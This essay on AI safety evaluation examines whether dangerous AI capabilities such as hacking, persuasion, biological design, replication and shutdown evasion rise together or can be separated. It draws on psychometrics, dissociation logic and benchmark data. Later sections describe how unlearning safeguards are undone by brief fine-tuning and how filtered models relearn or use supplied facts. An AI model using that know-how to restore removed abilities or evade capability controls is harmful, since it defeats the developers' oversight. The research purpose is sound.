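Psychologists have argued about what causes such correlations in people's test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a single general ability, which he called g. Godfrey Thomson (1916) replied that many small overlapping skills would produce the same correlations. Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) later suggested that separate skills strengthen one another as they develop. Any of the three mechanisms can produce the same correlation, for example 0.8 between hacking and persuasion scores.

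On Spearman's account, a correlation of 0.8 arises if one general ability is responsible for 80% of the variance in each test.

On Thomson's account, test scores correlate because the tests draw on many of the same skills, even though no single skill is general. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 800 of them. Any two tests will then share about 640 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.8 (640 / 800). This account is plausible for language models because nearly every test requires them to read instructions, keep track of details and write a clear answer.

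For mutual help, suppose that each skill's final level is its own starting strength plus half the final level of the other skill:

hacking = a + 0.5 × persuasion

persuasion = b + 0.5 × hacking

If a and b are unrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the two final levels is 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5²), again 0.8. Learning to program, for example, might help a model reason in steps, and better reasoning might then help it learn to program. But nobody has shown that learning to hack makes a model more persuasive.

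All three accounts are consistent with the same scores, but they differ on whether a developer could use training to remove one ability without harming another. On Spearman's account, damaging the general ability would make both hacking and persuasion worse. In Thomson's case, about 160 of the skills behind hacking play no part in persuasion, so the developer could remove those without harming persuasion. If hacking and persuasion only help each other during training, removing one from a finished model might not affect the other.

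Krakauer distinguishes between g as a statistical summary and g as a cause. A cost-of-living index summarises prices without causing them, and a general factor could summarise a model's abilities in the same way. It would still be useful for prediction, but a developer could not assume that the model contained a single thing to measure, raise or remove.

### The deep world and the contingent world

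Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want models that can do many things.

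In the example with release dates, d could be the growth of one underlying ability or the growth of developers' budgets, which they spread over hacking, persuasion and everything else. Scores rise together in either case, and the formulas are the same.

The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's champion Go program, could only play Go, which fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep world, because training on ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

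Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since such data would be largely unnecessary in a deep world. It adds that training on this data might still improve other skills, in which case the spending would be weak evidence.

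In a deep world, dangerous competences would improve without anyone intending it. In a contingent world, as Epoch AI puts it, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Developers have good commercial reasons to fund improvements in coding, finding security flaws and pleasant conversation, but hardly any to fund improvements in evading shutdown, so in a contingent world that ability should lag behind. Replication is less certain to lag, because customers want several of the skills it requires, such as setting up servers.

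Epoch AI suggests a test that could distinguish between the explanations for the general factor: find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that no model has trained on it, and check whether scores on it follow the factor. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model, though, when developers don't disclose their training data. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the factor seem more common than they are.

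A replication test is a reasonable candidate, since developers have little reason to train for it. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between replication and general scores, which is about as high as the correlations between ordinary benchmarks, as expected in a deep world. But the models in their sample varied widely in size, and that could have produced most of the correlation in a contingent world too.

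### Whether dangerous abilities follow the factor

Cyber offence has the most data. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, it rests on this formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary; Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

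The general index contains almost no cyber tests. Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI by adding 34 cyber tests, refitting the whole statistical model, and then estimating each AI model's capability from its cyber scores alone. If cyber offence followed the general factor closely, each AI model would score about the same on both indexes.

The leading models score similarly on the general and cyber indexes, with gaps of no more than about four points for the three models compared here. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 on the general index and 171 on the cyber index. GPT-5.5 scored 162 on the cyber index. Its general score was about 158, based on Epoch AI's statement that it was about eight points above GPT-5. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

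This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI scales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The two would stay close on average even if cyber ability were growing twice as fast. Epoch AI advises against using the index to compare long-term trends. The index can still show a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models that is better or worse at cyber tasks than its general score predicts.

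Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A model can therefore be ahead of the trend by more than the usual time between major releases.

If Mythos Preview was also 7 months ahead in everything else, however, the general factor fully accounts for its lead over the cyber trend. Checking this requires both a cyber score and a general score for the same model, but Epoch AI has only the cyber score for an early version of Mythos Preview. The cyber index also mostly measures how well models write exploits. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws, because there was no good benchmark for this and companies had greatly increased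 their spending on finding flaws when the model came out.

There is too little data on persuasion to draw a conclusion. Shanghai AI Lab's tests found near-zero correlations between hacking and persuasion, but they covered ten models, too few to rule out a general factor behind both. If hacking and persuasion each correlated at 0.7 with a general factor and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and a sample of ten models could still show a correlation near zero by chance.

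Noise in the tests would lower the measured correlation further. The laboratory's two measures of persuasion correlated at only about 0.5. If both measure the same ability and the rest is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 between persuasion and hacking would appear as about 0.35, even with a perfect hacking test. Researchers need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 60 for a correlation of 0.35. Even the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues covered only 19 models.

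The Fudan replication experiments covered 32 systems but mainly tested one part of the task, running a copy. Palisade tested more of the task, but on only a few models. For evasion, scores from three OpenAI models are far too few for a useful correlation.

More models would help only if researchers chose them well. Thirty models spread over five years would mostly show that newer models are better at everything, so it would be much fairer to test thirty models of similar size released within a few months of each other. Using downloadable models would make this affordable for replication and hacking. But such models differ less, so each test would need more tasks or participants to measure the differences accurately.

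## What it proves when one ability rises and another does not

A useful correlation needs dozens of models, but comparing two can also be informative. OpenAI's cyber scores rose steeply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while its scores for biological design hardly changed. A change in one ability but not another is called a dissociation. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have argued for decades about what dissociations prove.

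### Patients who lose one ability and keep another

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could still hold a few digits in mind, but he could not form lasting memories of new events. This suggests, but does not prove, that short-term and long-term memory are separate systems.

But forming lasting memories may simply be harder than holding digits in mind. Suppose both tasks draw on a single mental resource, g, and that holding digits takes 5 units of it while forming lasting memories takes 8. Damage that cuts g from 10 to 6 would then stop a patient from forming lasting memories but not from holding digits. *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, a 1988 book by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, discusses this problem at length. Growth in g can also make two competences look separable, since they will appear at different times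 if they need different amounts of it.

If another patient shows the reverse pattern, the two form a double dissociation, and the case for separate systems is much stronger. Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington studied such a patient, K.F., who could reliably repeat only a digit or two but learned lists of words normally. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, because anyone with enough g for the harder task has enough for the easier one.

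Shallice himself warned that even a system without separate modules might produce double dissociations. David Plaut gave an example in 1995, using an artificial neural network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, yet the network had no separate component for either kind of word. Plaut also found that the effects varied a lot among random injuries of equal severity, so two patients with opposite deficits might differ partly by chance.

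John Dunn and Kim Kirsner had raised another objection in 1988. The argument from difficulty assumes that both scores rise with the underlying ability. If one score falls as the ability rises, a single ability can produce a double dissociation. This could easily happen with language models. A more capable model may be better at hacking and also better at recognising dangerous biology questions, which it then refuses to answer, so its hacking score would rise while its biology score fell.

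### Plotting one test against another

State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, checks whether a single ability could explain a set of results. Each model becomes a point on a graph, with its score on one test, x, along the horizontal axis and its score on another, y, up the vertical axis. If one ability, g, drives both scores, then:

x = f(g)

y = h(g)

If f and h both rise with g, a model with a higher x cannot have a lower y. All the points then lie on a single rising curve. The curve can have any shape, including long stretches that are almost flat, so the two tests don't need a common scale. This is a big advantage when one test counts broken systems and the other measures prediction accuracy.

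Three imaginary models show how the method works:

| Model | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 52 |
| C | 45 | 70 |

The results for A and B alone are consistent with a single ability behind both scores. The hacking score doubled while the biology score rose by only two points, but a rising curve can pass through both results. C, however, is worse than B at hacking and better at biology, so no rising curve passes through B and C. A falling curve doesn't work either, because C is better than A at both tests. Dunn and Kirsner called this pattern a reversed association, and it rules out a single ability even if one of the scores falls as that ability rises.

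The divergence doesn't show what the additional factor is. A missing tool or a smaller token budget can move a model off the curve as effectively as a distinct skill can. For example, one Qwen model was better than another at breaking into machines but worse at making copies, and most of that reversal came from the scaffold. Even when the points lie on one curve, the two abilities may be separate ones that developers have always improved together.

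### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had rated Sol High in cybersecurity, while Astra reached Critical. One of the benchmarks behind these ratings was SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering on privately written programs. The success rate in a single attempt rose from 55.9% for Sol to 88.0% for Astra.

To decide whether a model has reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI gives it laboratory data and asks it to predict results that it has not seen. One test concerns AAV, a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies, and how well variants of its outer shell package. Another concerns how small changes affect SHP2, a human protein. A third concerns which bat coronaviruses enter cells through which mammals' versions of a protein called ACE2. OpenAI scores each test differently, but higher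 is better on all three:

| Test | Sol | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 entry | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

A helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 on the SHP2 test and 0.45 on the coronavirus test. The differences between the two versions' scores roughly indicate how much scores vary for reasons other than a new model generation. Given that variation, the 0.01 drop on the coronavirus test is meaningless, and the real gain on SHP2 is somewhere between a sixth and a third of the distance from Sol's score to the threshold. Astra also missed the threshold on a fourth test, of how a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host.

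In the third tracked category, AI self-improvement, Astra improved on Sol but did not reach the High threshold, so comparing only the ratings would miss the improvement. Astra found the cause of 78% of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI calls this a meaningful improvement over Sol. Astra also did better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model.

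On a state-trace graph that plots AAV packaging scores against SRE-Bench scores, the line from Sol to Astra is almost flat. A single ability could produce this line, because a rising curve can have a flat stretch. Comparing two models can rule out a single ability only if one score rises and the other clearly falls. Here the AAV packaging score fell only from 0.529 to 0.528, and with 1,100 predictions, chance alone gives each figure a margin of error of about 0.04.

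A third model could settle the matter if it matched Sol at reverse engineering but scored 0.60 on AAV packaging, because it would then be clearly worse than Astra at one task and better at the other.

### Why the biological design scores barely moved

Predicting how proteins behave may be a different skill from attacking software. Cyber offence draws on knowledge of code, which is abundant online, and a program can often check whether an attack has worked. Checking a prediction about a protein can take a laboratory experiment. If these differences explain why one ability rose and the other did not, the two can develop at different times for as long as biological feedback stays slow.

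Test difficulty does little to explain why the biological design scores did not rise like the SRE-Bench scores. A large improvement can look small when scores start near the bottom of the scale. Astra's odds of success on SRE-Bench were about 5.8 times Sol's, and the same improvement would raise a success rate of 1% to only about 5.5%. But the biological design scores are not close to the bottom of their scales. A simple method based on a downloadable protein model scores 0.288 on AAV packaging, and Sol and Astra had both covered more than three quarters of the distance from that baseline to the threshold. Difficulty could still matter if each test mixes cases that both models get right with cases that neither can.

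Limits in the data are harder to rule out. Laboratory measurements contain errors, and even a perfect predictor cannot predict random error. Suppose that true differences account for a share ρ of the variance in the measurements and error accounts for the rest. The best possible scores are then:

highest correlation = √ρ

highest share of variance explained = ρ

If ρ were 0.5, a perfect model would score about 0.71 on a test scored by correlation, such as AAV packaging. On SHP2, where the score is the share of variance explained, it would score 0.50 and miss OpenAI's threshold of 0.60. The model may also be given too little data to determine the answer. The SHP2 test covers 411 changes to the protein, and the model sees results for about half. The coronavirus test involves three viruses and 35 versions of ACE2, or at most 105 pairings.

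Sol cannot have reached such a limit on SHP2, since Astra scored higher. On AAV packaging, the nearly identical scores could mean that both models extracted about as much as the data allow, or that both used the same standard statistical methods. OpenAI's thresholds don't show whether higher scores are possible. OpenAI says that setting them was difficult for the three newest tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

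Targeted training could also have caused the difference. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it reported significant advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" together. The cyber gain may therefore be largely a by-product of training a better coding agent.

Results on other tests fit this explanation well. The table combines figures from OpenAI's release tables with one from SecureBio:

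| Test | Type of work | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Science through a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Automating professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding biological AI models from papers | 69% | 83% |
| GeneBench Pro | Biology | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

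Progress was slow on ordinary biology and chemistry tests as well as on tests of dangerous abilities, so OpenAI's safety training is unlikely to be the main reason. Progress was faster on some biological tasks. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of Astra on ReproBAIT, which measures how much of the published performance an agent achieves when it reproduces published work by itself. SecureBio also found that Astra was the first model it had tested to generate workable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power.

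Astra's gains therefore seem to depend more on the kind of work than on the subject. It improved most on tasks where an agent can write code, run it and correct its mistakes, and improved little on tasks where it had to know or predict a biological fact. Cyber offence happens to consist mostly of the first kind of work. A later model that can run its own laboratory experiments might improve at biological design in the same way.

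Whatever the cause, this is fairly good evidence that dangerous abilities can advance at different times, because one rose by a full risk level while measured progress in another almost stopped. But it is only one step by one developer, and it can't show that OpenAI could have produced Astra's cyber ability without the rest of its improvement as an agent.

### The search for a reverse case

A double dissociation would need two models, each clearly better than the other at one of the abilities. OpenAI's release tables make it possible to look for one. They list 16 capability results for both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, and Astra leads on 14 of them. These five include both exceptions:

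| Test | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (writing exploits) | 42.4% | 30.4% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Astra scores higher on ExploitGym, which tests exploit writing, and Fable 5.1 scores higher on the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so the two scores do not rise together across these models. Astra's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because ExploitGym has 869 challenges. But Fable 5.1's lead of 7.8 points is smaller than the average gain of 11.9 points that McFadyen and colleagues got on the same exam from a larger token budget, so a difference in budgets or search tools could have produced it.

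Reversals also occur within a single field. Sol beat Fable 5.1 by 72.7% to 67.4% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, but lost by 37.3% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contains a similar case within cyber offence. Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 65.6% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Two equally good models would differ by as much as the capture-the-flag gap about one time in five. If two hacking tests can rank models differently, a reversal between one hacking test and one biology test does not show that hacking and biology are distinct abilities. The reversal would have to appear across several tests of each.

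No published results clearly show one model ahead of another in one dangerous domain and behind it in a second. OpenAI's tables give no Claude scores on GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench or LifeSciBench, so they cannot show such a reversal between cyber offence and biology.

Sol and Astra come close to showing one ability rising while another falls. Astra is much better than Sol at hacking, but it scored 61.6% on a SecureBio biology test called WCB, compared with Sol's 67.6%. However, SecureBio's scores leave out refused questions, so the drop could merely reflect which questions each model refused. Astra also scored lower on a DNA design test that OpenAI is retiring, at 11.3% compared with 13.7%, but with 550 tasks a gap of that size could easily be luck. On SecureBio's virology test, Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen, so biology as a whole did not fall.

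In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, GPT-5.2 came second at hacking but last at changing votes, so at least one other model was worse at hacking but better at this form of persuasion. This also falls just short of showing that the two abilities are separable, because unwillingness to manipulate, rather than inability, could explain GPT-5.2's low score.

There would be convincing evidence that dangerous abilities are separable if one fully elicited model led on several cyber tests and another led on several tests of persuasion or biology, by margins well beyond chance. The lack of such a case is only weak evidence for a shared ability, because hardly anyone has looked for one.

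### How far open models trail in each domain

Open-weight models, whose weights are published, allow a different comparison. Closed models usually reach a given score first, so researchers can measure how many months later an open-weight model matches it. If a single ability drove every score, an open-weight model that matched a six-month-old closed model at hacking would match that model at everything else, so its lag would be the same in every domain. Like a state-trace graph, this comparison needs no common scale.

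In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The lag in cyber offence appears to be twice as long. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, on Epoch AI's cyber index in October.

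These results concern different models, dates and tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only in November. The choice of date matters as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared, and the lag grew to 93 days by December only because 29 days had passed. Other evaluators have found quite different lags:

| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
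| Epoch AI | Best models from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |

Epoch AI's two figures suggest that open models lag further behind in cyber offence, but CAISI found the opposite when it measured one model's overall and cyber abilities. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Open models therefore don't have a consistent weakness in cyber offence that would show it to be a separate ability.

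The lag also varies within cyber offence. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer long attacks to test with. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the same lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, so a lag of that length is not unique to dangerous abilities.

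Measuring lags in months can also exaggerate small differences. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April. Compared with Opus 4.6, which had the closest score, Kimi K3 was more than five months behind when its weights came out in late July. Compared with Mythos Preview, the first closed model known to have done at least as well, it was between three and four months behind, about the same as the 95-day lag that Raschka found for its general ability. The one-step difference between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 therefore determines whether Kimi K3 looks unusually weak at hacking or as good at it as at everything else.

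## Adding or removing one dangerous ability through training

When two finished models differ in their abilities, there are many possible explanations, because the models usually also differ in size, age, training data and developer. An experiment can rule out most of these by starting with two copies of one model. Researchers train one copy to be better or worse at hacking, then test both copies on hacking and persuasion. If the copies differ in hacking but not in persuasion, training can separate the two abilities, at least with that method.

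If both abilities change, the cause is less clear. They may rely on the same underlying skills, or the training material may have covered both. It also matters whether training adds or removes an ability. A developer might be able to add hacking skill to a model without changing its coding skill, but not to remove its coding skill without also weakening its hacking.

### Hacking skill as a by-product

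In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They say its hacking skills emerged as a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made it much better at repairing flaws.

Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump on ExploitGym, where Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of 898 flaws in the intended way and Mythos Preview exploited 157. Mythos Preview improved on all three kinds of target: the Linux kernel, Chrome's V8 engine and a range of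 open-source programs. Narrow training on one kind of target would probably not have produced gains on all three.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence supports the size of the jump in exploit writing but does not test its cause. The review also contains signs that the gain was uneven. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so exploit writing may have been the bottleneck that general improvement removed.

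Anthropic's explanation fits what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, in which progress on one underlying ability improves everything. But it is a developer's account of its own model, with no differently trained copy for comparison. A model "not explicitly trained" in security may also have had relevant practice, because training it to write good code probably involves fixing many bugs, some of which are security flaws.

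### Claude Opus 5 and the limits of leaving out cyber training

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is closer to a natural experiment. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

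| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, runs with any success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, runs with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model has to find an unknown flaw in an open-source program and exploit it as far as it can. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier model found.

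Opus 5 wrote complete Firefox exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had trained neither model on cyber tasks. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks. The early version finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in 8 of 10 attempts. This is fairly strong evidence that training a much better general agent also makes it better at hacking, whether or not the developer wants that.

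Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 seems to support the view that dangerous abilities are distinct skills. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests and was comparable at AI research, but it was clearly worse at writing exploits. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but much weaker at exploiting them.

Test ceilings could produce the same pattern, though. Mythos 5 had at least some success in 225 Firefox runs and produced a complete exploit in 221 of them, while Opus 5 did so in 131 of 218. Both models had some success in about 90% of runs, which may be the most that the supplied crashes allow. If so, a difference in a single ability would show up only on the harder part of the task. The Firefox test also measures the ability to find flaws poorly, because Anthropic provides the crashes.

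Persuasion may have improved less than hacking. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, in which an AI tries to sway the public through many messages or accounts. The model remained well below the level needed to run one by itself. This result doesn't show that the general training left the ability unchanged, because a model can improve a great deal and still fall short of a threshold.

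### A model trained specially for hacking

OpenAI has tried to add cyber ability to a model. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained further on specialised tasks such as finding zero-days and combining several exploits into one attack. Only approved security professionals can use it.

The clearest change was in willingness. On a set of advanced cyber requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0%, compared with 1.5% for Sol and 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model. The results for ability were mixed:

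| Test | Better model |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding new flaws and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding flaws and writing detailed reports | Sol |
| ExploitBench, limit of 300 turns | Sol |

OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber scored low on reports because it sometimes writes shorter, less detailed ones. On ExploitBench, the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns instead of 300. Sol needed fewer tokens for the same work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason for longer. Fewer refusals and more computation could therefore account for some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's gains on the other two tests.

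The extra training improved some cyber skills more than others, even though all of them involve software flaws. It also improved hacking ability less than OpenAI's next general-purpose model did. GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed at Sol's rating of High, whereas GPT-6 Astra, released a month later, reached Critical. Astra's training may have included security tasks too, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of general and specialised training.

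GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol share a starting point, so comparing them would be a good test of whether training can raise hacking ability alone. OpenAI's announcement covers only cybersecurity, but anyone with access to both models could give them the same tests of persuasion, biology and ordinary coding. If the two scored alike on those tests but GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher on ExploitGym, that would show that training can raise hacking ability without raising the others. For persuasion, the reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues already provides a cleaner case.

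### Filtering the training data

Removing an ability is a harder test of separability than adding one. In one approach, data filtering, the developer deletes text about a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch on the same amount of text. One learned from unfiltered data, while the others learned from data without documents related to biological threats. The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless.

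O'Brien and colleagues measured the loss of ability with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about facts that relate to biological threats but are not themselves dangerous. They left out questions that other models could answer by looking only at the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

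Training can also separate more closely related abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, which shares much of the same vocabulary. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents because a harmless document can contain a few useful sentences on the unwanted subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French in this way, from phrases scattered through English pages.

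The largest models in this experiment had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, they scored at about chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. When they answered consumers' health questions in their own words, they were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford also express the loss in computing power. They found how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one:

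slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to match it

For the largest models, token filtering caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The token-filtered model was therefore only about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model given 1/7,000 of the training. The slowdown grew with model size, so the method may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford also cite filtering experiments from 2025 by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that removing whole documents can suppress knowledge related to weapons.

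These are the best demonstrations that a developer can remove one area of knowledge and leave related areas nearly intact. But the models were small, and the tests consisted mostly of questions. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities.

### Unlearning and how quickly knowledge returns

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced one method in 2024, together with the WMDP questions. Such methods typically train the model on two sets of text, to disrupt its internal activity on the dangerous subject and preserve it on everything else.

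On ordinary tests, this can look as good as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method of this kind. Both had similarly small effects on general abilities, and circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores on WMDP-Bio slightly more.

O'Brien and colleagues found a difference between circuit breaking and filtering when they trained the models further. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the new training text came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with biological threats. That text could hardly have taught the model the missing facts, so the model must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not rise after the same training. The researchers also note that people can consistently undo earlier safeguards for open models with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

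They then tried to teach the filtered models the filtered-out subject directly. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That is more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after training, but each attack still took only about 17 hours on two processors. An attacker's main obstacle may be finding good material. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 making the WMDP questions and texts.

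The speed of relearning matters for separability because a low score can mean either that an ability is gone or that the model no longer shows it. If the ability returns after a little unrelated training, the model had lost very little of it. If the ability stays missing through thousands of steps of relevant training, removal is much more plausible.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against further training combined with supplied text.

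So the filtered models lacked the facts but could still read a passage and apply it. This supports the view that knowledge is separable from general skill. It also limits how much safety the separation provides, since an agent with a web browser can often look up the facts its developer filtered out.

### The attempt to hold back hacking in Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, one of its strongest public models, in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities "differentially", meaning more than its other abilities. It did not explain the method.

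Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at difficult software engineering and at reading detailed images. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, it was better overall but similar in cyber offence. It scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6.

This is roughly what selective reduction should produce, but it is weak evidence that the reduction worked. Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, which tests finding information online, an ability Anthropic had no obvious reason to suppress. A new model can fail to improve, or get worse, on one test without anyone intending it. The evidence lacks a comparison with a copy of Opus 4.7 that had the same general training but no attempt at reduction. If that copy had scored 80% on CyberGym, the reduction would have lowered the score by about 7 points, whereas a score of 73% would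 mean it had no effect.

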